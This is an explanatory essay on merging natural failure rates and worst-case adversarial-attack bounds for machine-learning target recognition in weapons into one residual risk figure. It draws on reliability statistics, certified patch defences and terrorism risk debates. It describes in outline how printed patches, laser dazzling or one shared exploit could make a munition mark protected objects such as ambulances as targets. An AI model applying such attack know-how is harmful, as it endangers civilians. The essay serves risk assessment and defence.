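# Combining natural failure rates and worst-case attack claims for military AI into one residual risk figure

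## The two kinds of claim and the formula that joins them

A machine-learning component is software that has learned a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In a weapon, the task may be to tell a tank from an ambulance in a camera image. The component sometimes fails without enemy interference because the light is bad, a wall hides half the vehicle, or the training images contained nothing like it. An enemy can also make it fail, for instance by covering an object with a printed pattern that causes recognition errors. Engineers collect separate evidence on these two dangers. They test the component at random to learn how often it errs in ordinary use, and they attack it themselves or use mathematical proof to learn how badly it can perform against an opponent.

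The officials who must accept or refuse the weapon want to know its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. A short formula combines both findings into one figure for that risk. Somebody must also supply the probability of an attack, and it is debatable whether the resulting figure is worth having.

### Failure in ordinary use

The natural failure rate, written p, is how often the component fails in ordinary use. Measuring it requires a definition of ordinary use. Reliability engineers provide one with an operational profile, the assumed distribution of situations the system will meet, and draw their tests from it. A profile for a munition's camera might put 30% of engagements at dusk, 5% in snow, and 0.5% with a civilian bus in view.

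Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, whose group included two researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, give the exact definition for software that sorts images into classes:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a possible input, Op(x) is its probability density under the operational profile, and I(x) equals 1 if the software misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs the software misclassifies, so λ is the chance that it will misclassify the next random input. If only the harmful kind of misclassification is counted, λ is p.

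So p always describes a component together with a profile. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, noted that an ordinary operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. The profile must also include rare situations. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls it a principle of fundamental importance that testers describe the infrequent and exceptional cases as well as the common ones. This is awkward for a weapon, because the bus in the picture is rare but matters most.

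Tests often produce no failures, but the true failure rate p may still be above zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high it could be. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such test series. So 3/n is an upper confidence bound, which means that this method gives a value below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

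The bound depends heavily on the amount of testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case in which 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. The 167 patients were too few to show that the new agent was as safe as the old one, although nothing suggested that it was worse.

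More tests or a lower confidence level will reduce the figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate that 4,602 demands without a failure support a failure rate below 0.001 at 99% confidence, while about 3,000 would be enough at 95%. They assume that whoever or whatever judges the tests recognises every failure, and that each situation is as likely to occur in testing as in use. An enemy who chooses the situation violates the second assumption.

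### Failure under attack

A conditional worst-case claim has the form "if an attack within these limits occurs, the chance of failure is at most w". The limits describe a bounded adversary, meaning an attacker with stated knowledge, resources and means. For example, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) specifies an attacker who wants a vehicle to go undetected from the air, knows the detector's entire design, and can lay printed patterns on the vehicle's roof or on the ground around it. A claim about that attacker does not cover one who dazzles the camera with a laser, or indicate how likely the attack is.

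We can estimate w in two ways, and a study of traffic signs shows how much the results can differ. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, assume an attacker who may place one square patch, covering 2.4% of the image, anywhere and with any content. Their defence, an existing method called PatchCleanser, blanks out parts of the image with masks from a grid of 36, arranged so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. To certify an image, they run the classifier on the clean image under each mask and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in total. If the classifier reads the sign correctly every time, a theorem guarantees that no permitted patch can change the defended answer. Their best model earned this guarantee on 60.0% of 2,000 test images, so permitted patches can cause failure on at most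 40.0% of them.

The same researchers also attacked the model with a patch computed for each image, and the defended classifier was wrong 14.3% of the time.

Both figures are correct, and the true worst case lies somewhere between them. Proof gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the failures that testers find give a lower bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) expresses this in terms of accuracy, with certified accuracy as the lower bound on worst-case accuracy and accuracy under tested attacks as the upper bound. The attacks in the traffic-sign study could have been much stronger, because Saxena and colleagues computed their patches against the classifier without its defence and put them at random positions. Defences supported only by tests often fail once attackers adapt to them, according to *CertMask* (2025),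 a paper on a related masking method. Stronger attacks make testing more informative, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, but testing still gives only a lower bound on failure. An engineer who enters 0.143 for w is therefore treating it as an upper bound, although a cleverer enemy could exceed it.

The theorem covers every permitted patch on the images the researchers checked, but not images they never saw. For traffic signs in general, the 40% is therefore an estimate from a sample of 2,000, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. That figure also includes mistakes unrelated to an attack, since the defended classifier misread 6.3% of the clean images. So w is the total failure rate under attack, not an amount to add to p.

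### The formula

Let q be the attack probability, the estimated chance that an attack occurs. The merged figure R is then

R = (1 − q)p + qw

An attack occurs with probability q, in which case the component fails at rate w. Otherwise it fails at rate p. R is the average of the two rates, weighted by q and 1 − q respectively.

As an example, an imaginary munition carries a camera and a target-recognition component. The failure of concern is that the component marks a protected object, such as an ambulance, as a target. The developers of Design A ran 3,000 random tests without seeing this happen, so by the rule of three p is at most 0.001 per engagement. They can claim only that w is at most 0.4 against a stated camouflage-patch attack, in which the enemy may fix a pattern of limited size to the protected object. An enemy might do this to draw fire away from its own vehicles or to have the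 other side blamed for the strike.

Suppose q is 0.01. Out of 1,000 engagements, 990 are free of attack and yield about one failure between them. The other ten involve a patch, and yield four. That makes about five failures in 1,000, or R = 0.005. Other values of q give very different answers:

| Attack probability q | Natural part, (1 − q)p | Attack part, qw | Merged figure R |
|---|---|---|---|
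| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0400 | 0.0409 |

These values of R use the upper bounds for p and w, so they are meant as ceilings, but they are ceilings only under certain conditions. R rises 29-fold across the rows because the guess about the enemy changes, while the munition stays the same. The attack part overtakes the natural part once q passes roughly one engagement in 400, and beyond that point further random testing does little to lower R. Starting from q = 0.01, another 3,000 tests without a failure would halve the bound on p and lower R from 0.0050 to 0.0045. An analyst who instead changes q from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers R to 0.0030 without any further testing.

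Bishop and colleagues reach the same formula for a system that faces no attacker. They consider an expert who believes that a failure rate is below y but admits a probability x of being wrong. In the worst case, the system always fails when the expert is wrong, and the chance of failure is x + y − xy. This is R with q = x, p = y and w = 1. An expert who is 99% confident that the rate is below 0.001 can therefore support a figure of only about 0.011, most of which comes from the 1% of doubt.

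### Keeping the units the same

All the quantities in the formula must refer to the same unit, such as an engagement, a mission or a year. Engineers choose different units for different kinds of system. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) treats failures per demand as the natural measure for systems that answer occasional demands, and failures per hour as the natural measure for systems that run continuously. Littlewood gives an example of each requirement: one failure in 1,000 demands for the protection software of a British nuclear reactor, and one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. Comparing or adding the two requires knowing how many demands arise in an hour.

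The mistake is easy to make with attacks, because tests produce a rate per engagement while intelligence staff tend to think in longer periods. Suppose they estimate a 0.1 chance that the enemy uses patches at some point in the coming year, and the force expects 100 engagements in that year. Entering 0.1 for q gives Design A an R of 0.041 per engagement, which is right only if an enemy who has patches uses them in every engagement of the year. If the patches would appear in only one of the 100 engagements, the chance for any given engagement is 0.1 divided by 100, or 0.001, and R is 0.0014.

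The formula can also be applied per year, but then p and w have to change as well. If the engagements are independent, 100 of them at 0.001 each give a 9.5% chance of at least one natural failure in a year without attack. In a year with one attacked engagement, the chance of at least one failure is about 46%. The merged figure is 0.9 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.46, or about 0.13 per year, for the same munition and enemy that gave 0.0014 per engagement.

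### One figure or separate claims

One reason to merge the two claims is that decision-makers need a common scale to choose between a design that does better in ordinary use and one that does better under attack. Another is that a component's risk has to fit into a calculation for the system around it. Bishop and colleagues recall the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain in the early 1990s, where the software protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The engineers could rely less on the software and more on the backup because the reliability of both was measured on the same scale.

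Dong and colleagues make a similar argument for machine learning. They start from a tolerable risk for the whole system, divide it among the components, and ask whether each component's failure probability falls below its share. They argue that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, so nobody needs to show that failures are impossible. However, their probability concerns inputs drawn from an operational profile, and someone must still provide q to account for a deliberate attacker. A supporter of merging can answer that an authority that fields a weapon with w = 0.4 has presumably formed some view of how rare the attack will be, even if it never writes down q, and should state that view where others can check it.

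The opposing view is that the merged figure hides its weakest input. In Design A, p rests on 3,000 tests and w on a proof or a determined search, but q may rest on one analyst's judgement, and R does not show this difference. Take a second component that fails five times in 1,000 engagements whether or not anyone attacks it. Its R is 0.005 at every value of q, the same as Design A's at q = 0.01. If attacks then prove ten times as common as expected, R stays at 0.005 for the second component but rises to 0.041 for Design A. Someone who saw only the original merged figures would have thought them equally safe. On this view, the authority should set an acceptance threshold, or maximum acceptable value, for each claim and refuse a weapon that exceeds either one. Zhao gives the idea some support by using worst-case results in arguments about security and failure probabilities in arguments about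 safety, but does not propose separate thresholds.

Winkler and colleagues show, in a warning relevant to both camps, that a cautious input can produce a falsely reassuring output. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder came out at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. In the merged figure, a higher p always raises R, so this reversal cannot happen. Designs can still be ranked wrongly, however, because the component with the higher bound may simply have had fewer tests.

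### Who decides

In the United States, the approval a weapon needs depends partly on how much it does by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons, and some semi-autonomous ones, need a senior review on top of the usual weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve such a system before formal development. The first two must approve it again before fielding, along with the under secretary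 for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Programme staff also follow a military safety standard under which they assign each hazard a probability level.

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets the rules for the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Under the 2023 text, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. For Design A, a new kind of camouflage patch could be such a change.

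## What probability theory allows the formula to prove

The merged figure follows from the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event is the sum of its chances in separate cases. Every engagement either involves an attack or does not, so

P(failure) = P(no attack) × P(failure given no attack) + P(attack) × P(failure given attack)

In symbols, this is R = (1 − q)p + qw. With the true values, the equation is exact for any component and any enemy. It holds even if attacks are correlated with the conditions that cause natural failures, because each rate refers only to its own kind of engagement.

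Nobody knows the true values of p and w for Design A, the imaginary munition. Its developers know only that p is at most 0.001 and w is at most 0.4. Entering these upper bounds in the formula is guaranteed to give an upper bound on the residual risk only under conditions that the exact equation does not need.

### From an exact equation to a ceiling

Rearranging the formula gives R = p + q(w − p). Since q lies between 0 and 1, a higher p or w never lowers R. A higher q raises R only if w exceeds p. So R is an upper bound on the true risk if p, w and q are all upper bounds and the bound on w is at least as high as the bound on p.

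That last condition can fail when a team has a strong proof but few random tests. Suppose the proof shows that w is at most 0.005, but 300 failure-free tests show only that p is at most 0.01. If q is at most 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.0075. But if the enemy never attacks and p is 0.01, the risk is 0.01, which is above that ceiling.

A smaller problem is that testers measure p over the whole operational profile, while the equation needs the failure rate in engagements the enemy does not attack. If the enemy attacks only in clear daylight, when the component seldom errs by itself, the remaining engagements are harder than average. Their failure rate can be as high as p/(1 − q), or 0.00101 for Design A with q = 0.01. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) derives the same limit for the correct records in a data set where a known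 share is wrong.

The analyst can avoid both problems by dropping the factor 1 − q and using p + qw. This sum cannot fall below the true risk, because the failures in unattacked engagements are only some of the failures the component would have had with no enemy. For Design A, the sum is 0.00500, compared with 0.00499 from the weighted average.

A similar but more serious question applies to the failure rate under attack. In the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues, 40% was the share of test images on which some permitted patch might succeed. Dong and colleagues call this type of measure "averaged worst-case" robustness, since it takes the worst possible patch for each image and then averages over images. The average limits the failure rate under attack only if the attacks fall on the same mix of scenes as the test images. For Design A, 0.4 therefore has to be an upper limit on the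 failure rate for whichever engagements the enemy picks.

If q is wholly unknown, the formula shows only that the risk lies between p and w. For Design A, that means between 0.001 and 0.4, a 400-fold range. Horowitz and Manski reach the corresponding result for faulty data, which restrict the possible truth if there is any limit below 100% on the share of bad records, but not if there is no limit. Even a crude cap on q narrows the range. If q is at most 0.1, the top of Design A's range drops from 0.4 to 0.041.

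### Adding up the doubts

The ceilings themselves may be wrong. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, work out how confident an assessor can be after combining two uncertain bounds. If the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5% + 5%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This is true whether or not the two errors are independent. The joint confidence is 90% if the errors never coincide, 90.25% if they are independent, and 95% if they always occur together. By confidence, Littlewood and Povyakalo mean an assessor's degree of belief, but the same addition works for bounds that statisticians compute from tests.

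The merged figure R has three inputs, so 95% confidence in each input's bound guarantees only 85% confidence in the bound on R. To guarantee 95% for R, the analyst could require about 98.3% for each input. Design A would then need about 4,100 failure-free random tests, instead of 3,000, to keep the ceiling on p at 0.001.

Often q is a best guess rather than a bound. Suppose the analyst thinks the true value is as likely to lie above the guess as below it. The doubts are then 5% for p, 5% for w and 50% for q, so the guaranteed confidence in R is 40%. Better evidence on p and w could raise that to 50% at most.

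A ceiling held with 90% confidence is also different from an average. Littlewood and Povyakalo give an example in which the product of two quantities limits a system's failure rate. If an assessor is 95% confident that one quantity is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that the other is below 0.01, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the product is below one in ten million. But the same beliefs limit the *average* failure rate only to about 0.05. Almost all of that comes from the remaining 5% doubt, as in the calculation by Bishop and colleagues.

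For Design A, an assessor might take q = 0.01 as given and be 95% sure of each of the other ceilings. If the remaining doubt could mean certain failure, the average of R over the assessor's beliefs may be as high as 0.055, eleven times the figure of 0.005. A consistent assessor should give this average when an official asks for the chance that the munition will fail in its next engagement. One remedy, which Littlewood and Povyakalo also use, is to add a looser limit that the assessor regards as certain. If the engineers can rule out any p above 0.01, the highest possible average falls to 0.0057. A modest claim that is beyond doubt can therefore lower the average more than a stronger claim held with 95% confidence.

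### When an input is not a ceiling

Attack testing gives a lower bound on w, but this calculation needs an upper bound. Suppose the developers of Design A had no proof and entered 0.143 for w, the failure rate under tested attacks in the traffic-sign study. With q = 0.01, R would be 0.0024. A better attack within the same limits might succeed 40% of the time, and the true figure would then be 0.0050. The 0.0024 combines upper bounds on p and q with a lower bound on w, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on R, and further random testing cannot fix this.

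*Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) reported that researchers typically broke a new defence within a few months of its publication. A weapon stays in service for years, so the w that testers measured at acceptance may hold only against that year's attacks.

A floor on the risk can justify refusing a weapon, though not accepting one. If the enemy can do what the testers did and will attack in at least 5% of engagements, the risk from attack is at least 0.05 × 0.143, or about 0.007. An authority whose limit is 0.005 can refuse the weapon on that evidence.

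A proven ceiling holds only for the attacks the proof covers. Schwerdtner and colleagues pointed out that proof methods usually considered changes to an image up to a certain mathematical size, while realistic attacks often have no such limit. An enemy who dazzles the camera with a laser is attacking Design A without using a permitted patch, so the formula has no term for that engagement. To add one, let r be the chance of an attack outside the stated limits, and assume that such an attack always succeeds. The ceiling becomes p + qw + r. If r is 0.005, Design A's figure doubles to 0.010.

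Nuclear engineers have faced the same gap. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US assessment of accident risks at nuclear plants, objected that no list of accident scenarios could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answered by adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability to assign it. They noted that one piece of evidence is always available: no scenario in this category has happened yet, because any that had would have its own entry.

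This evidence is weak for a new weapon, because there have been no engagements in which a surprise could have occurred. After 3,000 engagements without a surprise, the rule of three would give r an upper limit of 0.001, provided future enemies behave like past ones. Leaving r out of the formula is equivalent to setting it to zero.

### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians have long used a general version of the merged figure. In Huber's contamination model, a known distribution F produces most observations, and an arbitrary distribution H produces a small share of them, written ε:

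(1 − ε)F + εH

The model is named after the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in 1964 to study how gross errors in a few measurements can spoil an estimate. For the weapon, F describes ordinary engagements, H describes engagements under attack, and ε is q.

*An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) sets out bounds that require no knowledge of H. If an event has probability p under F, its probability under the mixture lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε. The lower end applies if H never produces the event, and the upper end if H always does. For Design A, with ε = q = 0.01, the range is 0.00099 to 0.01099. A worst-case claim of w = 0.4 restricts H to distributions under which the component fails at most 40% of the time, which lowers the upper end to (1 − q)p + qw, or 0.00499. On this reading, the merged figure is the highest risk compatible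 with the evidence, and the proof behind w has reduced it by slightly more than half.

The same reasoning works for losses of different sizes. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) gives the general rule, which is to add 1 − ε times the ordinary expected loss to ε times the largest possible loss. Suppose the loss is the number of civilians harmed, and one engagement could harm up to 50. With q = 0.01, the attack part alone is 0.5 civilians per engagement. A worst-case claim about how often the component fails would reduce this figure, but it would still depend heavily on the largest number of civilians one engagement could harm.

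Huber's model suits an intelligent enemy because H can be any distribution the enemy chooses, but ε is difficult to set. Horowitz and Manski argue that statistical methods for resisting bad data always assume some limit on the share of errors, even when their users do not state it. For ordinary data, experience can guide that limit, and they quote a textbook's judgement that 1–10% of gross errors is normal in routine data. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* uses ε for the uncertainty left by a small training set, which shrinks as examples accumulate. But testing does not reduce the probability of an attack, which may grow with w because a weapon that is easy to fool is more tempting to attack.

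### Multiplying claims of different kinds

The attack part of the formula multiplies a judgement about an enemy by a claim about software. Safety engineers have a well-developed example of multiplying such unlike quantities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, start from Sizewell B's complex software protection system and its simple hardware backup. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so protection is lost only if both fail on the same demand.

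Multiplying the two failure rates would be unsafe. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will generally fail more often than once in a million, because a demand that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby therefore make a different kind of claim about the simple channel. They call it perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use, and estimate the chance that it is *not* perfect. Let pA be the failure rate of the complex channel A, and pB the chance that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

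1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.
4. The chance of both is therefore pA × pB, which is a ceiling on the system's failure rate.

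The third step contains the independence condition, which is that once pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect must not change the chance that A fails on a random demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain this with two urns in a paper on almost perfect backup channels. One urn contains every demand the system might meet, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other contains every program B's developers might have written, with black balls for the flawed ones. Drawing a ball from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

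Zhao and colleagues also relax the definition of perfection to let B fail at a rate δ so small that nobody expects a failure in the system's lifetime. For a reactor with about 100 demands in 50 years, δ would be about 0.0001. The ceiling becomes δ(1 − pB) + pA × pB, which has the same form as the merged figure, with a flawed backup in place of an attack.

Assessors do not know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Someone who sees A fail may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, and then trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by reserving a probability C that a shared fault defeats both channels. The ceiling is then C + (1 − C) × PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates in the absence of such a fault. With C at 0.00001, PA at 0.001 and PB at 0.01, the result is about 0.00002, half of which comes from C. British assessors commonly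 refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 0.0001 or 0.00001, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as an allowance for doubts that cannot be fully removed.

The product qw does not require independence as long as w is the failure rate in the engagements that the enemy attacks. But the result can be wrong when an analyst multiplies figures that different people collected separately. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the proof for Design A contains a mistake that leaves an opening, and a 0.01 chance of attack. Multiplying them gives a 0.0001 chance of an attack on a munition with an opening. At Sizewell, the discovery of a flaw in the backup does not cause a demand on it. An enemy, however, may attack because it has discovered an opening, and the chance of an opening and an attack together could then be as high as 0.01.

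Averaging over possible enemies can also make q and w dependent. Suppose intelligence staff consider two enemies equally likely. One attacks in 2% of engagements and succeeds 70% of the time. The other never attacks, and would succeed only 10% of the time if it did. The average q is 0.01 and the average w is 0.4, so their product is 0.004, but the correct attack part is half of 0.02 × 0.7, or 0.007. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that adding one standard deviation to each average before multiplying gives a figure that is never too low, whatever the form of dependence. Here that figure is 0.02 × 0.7, or 0.014, which is twice the correct value.

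### One exploit against a whole fleet

Even a correct R applies to only one engagement. Suppose a force fires 100 copies of Design A, each in its own engagement, with q = 0.01 and w = 0.4. The expected number of failures due to attack is 100 × 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4. This holds whether or not the attacks are independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

If separate enemy units decide independently whether to attack each munition, there is a 67% chance of no attack failure and a 27% chance of exactly one. The chance of five or more is less than one in 10,000. Suppose instead that the enemy has a 1% chance of finding a single exploit, a pattern that works against this model of munition, and will use it in every engagement if found. Then there is a 99% chance of no attack failures and a 1% chance that all 100 munitions face the attack, in which case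 about 40 of them mark a protected object as a target.

The failures could be even more closely linked. The 0.4 may be the chance that the pattern works at all, in which case it defeats either every copy or none.

| How the attacks are related | Expected attack failures | Chance of no attack failure | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks | 0.4 | 67% | Less than one in a billion |
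| One exploit, each munition fails with chance 0.4 | 0.4 | 99% | 1% |
| One exploit that defeats all or none | 0.4 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A shared exploit is a realistic worry for machine learning. Schwerdtner and colleagues note that an attack built against one neural network often works against another that does a similar task, so the attacker may not need access to the target. The worry is greater for copies of one munition, because they run identical software.

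R is the same in all three rows because an average adds up probability times harm, so a 1% chance of 40 failures contributes as much as a 40% chance of one. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason, writing that "a single number is not a big enough concept". They proposed a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also notes that expected values do not show whether the total comes from many small losses or a few large ones. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. For the 100 munitions, the curve for separate attacks falls almost to zero after three or four failures, while the curve for a shared exploit starts much lower, at 1%, and stays there until about 30.

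Which fleet looks safer depends on what the authority fears. If any strike on an ambulance is intolerable, separate attacks are worse, because they produce at least one such strike in 33% of cases, compared with 1% for the shared exploit. If the authority could accept an isolated error but not dozens in one operation, the shared exploit is worse. An official who has only R cannot tell whether the fleet faces separate attacks or a shared exploit, and cannot work out its chance of getting through without a failure. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn about inferring that chance from an average failure rate. A component known to have a 1% chance of failing in each engagement has a 37% chance of completing 100 without failure. If there is instead a 1% chance that it always fails and a 99% chance that it never does, the average failure rate is the same, but the chance of completing all 100 is 99%.

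A single curve is enough only if q is known. Kaplan and Garrick recommend a family of curves when the inputs are uncertain. With a shared exploit, increasing q from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the chance of about 40 failures from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

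## How an attacker's choices change the terms of the formula

An analyst who computes the merged figure fixes q and w in advance, as if the enemy's plans were a kind of weather. A real enemy can study the munition, look for its weak points and decide whether an attack is worth the trouble. US terrorism analysts argued about this problem between 2008 and 2011. Their dispute concerned a formula that closely resembles the attack part of the merged figure:

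Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. The first two terms correspond to q and w. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used versions of the formula to compare dangers and allocate grants.

Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the product omits correlations among its terms, and that these correlations can reverse a ranking. In the earlier case of two equally likely enemies, only one of whom ever attacks, multiplying the averages gave Design A an attack part of 0.004 instead of the correct 0.007. A rival design that either enemy would defeat half the time has an attack part of 0.005 by both methods. Multiplying the averages therefore wrongly ranks Design A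 as safer from attack than the rival.

Cox also argued that users cannot add the scores of separate targets or use them to find the best division of a protection budget.

### The case for the product

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of attack probabilities. They were responding to a 2008 critique of the DHS bioterrorism model by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government. The committee wanted DHS to represent terrorists as opponents who observe American defences and choose accordingly.

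Ezell and colleagues called expected loss a useful first-order indicator against which officials can measure a policy's benefit. They agreed that the probability of attack is the hardest term to estimate. But experts who cannot give an absolute figure can often compare two attacks, for instance by judging how much harder it is to build a nuclear device than to spread radioactive material taken from a hospital.

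They also pointed out that governments already act on judgements about enemies, usually in vaguer language. In 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department readers had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his fellow authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. Stating the odds as a number would at least have revealed this disagreement.

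Ezell and colleagues responded to the problem of adaptation by arguing that every probability is conditional on present knowledge. They said analysts should estimate the probabilities from current defences and current enemy aims, then estimate them again when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and the conditioning that engineers do for machines. Their example was countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles, which analysts expected to deter terrorists from using those missiles against airliners. Because it is very hard to know whether an enemy has noticed a new defence, they advised showing officials the old estimate beside the revised one.

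On this view, q = 0.01 for Design A is shorthand for the chance of attack given that design, its current safeguards and what the enemy now knows. A different design needs a different q.

### Attackers who use the estimate

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) disputes the claim that there is no fundamental difference between estimating a machine's failure rate and estimating an enemy's behaviour. Unlike a machine, an enemy may react to the estimate.

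In the first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking and carries out the third. It avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. Whatever ranking the experts produce, the top two attacks will not happen. In the second example, the attacker has little idea what will work and copies the defender's judgement of which attack is most likely to succeed, so any ranking proves correct, even one from a random number generator.

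Vulnerability also depends on the attacker's decisions. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who waits until the day's chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 each day. An attacker with a minimum of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One with a minimum of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The target is the same in both cases, so nobody can state the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" without knowing how patient the attacker is. This is one more reason why Design A's 0.4 has to be a limit for any engagement and not an average.

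Past attacks are a poor guide for a related reason. Brown and Cox give invented records in which one method of attack succeeded 46% of the time and another only 11%. The first looks like the one to defend against. But elite attackers had carried out most attacks by the first method, and ordinary attackers most of those by the second:

| Attackers | Success with first method | Success with second method |
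|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with the second method. A defender who blocks the first method and pushes attackers towards the second will roughly double the attackers' success rate.

### What the attacker can find out

Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender does not know. Brown and Cox show this with an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that Plan A has a 30% chance of success and Plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or for both, which cuts the deaths from either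 to 200,000.

If the attacker can learn nothing more, it will choose Plan B, so the defender should prepare for Plan B. This saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 from splitting the defence.

Now suppose the attacker can discover beforehand whether Plan B would work. Plan B has a 0.6 chance of working, and the attacker uses it if it would. Otherwise the attacker uses Plan A, which has a 0.3 chance of working. Defending only against Plan B still saves 540,000 expected lives. Splitting the defence now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so it is now the better choice.

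In a third case, the attacker can research both plans. It uses Plan A if that would work, Plan B if only that would work, and neither if both would fail. The figures in the example give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can research | Defend only against Plan B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

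In the third case, the chance of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attack that goes ahead now succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore also 0.72, compared with 0.6 when the attacker could not do any research. Brown and Cox describe this case as the one with the lowest risk because it is the only one in which the attacker might give up, but by their own numbers the risk can rise while q falls.

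The example is a strong argument against assigning Plan B a probability of 1 just because it looks like the better bet. It is a weaker argument against multiplying probabilities, since Brown and Cox do that themselves to obtain 576,000, after working out how the attacker's choice depends on what it learns.

### The letters and the official review

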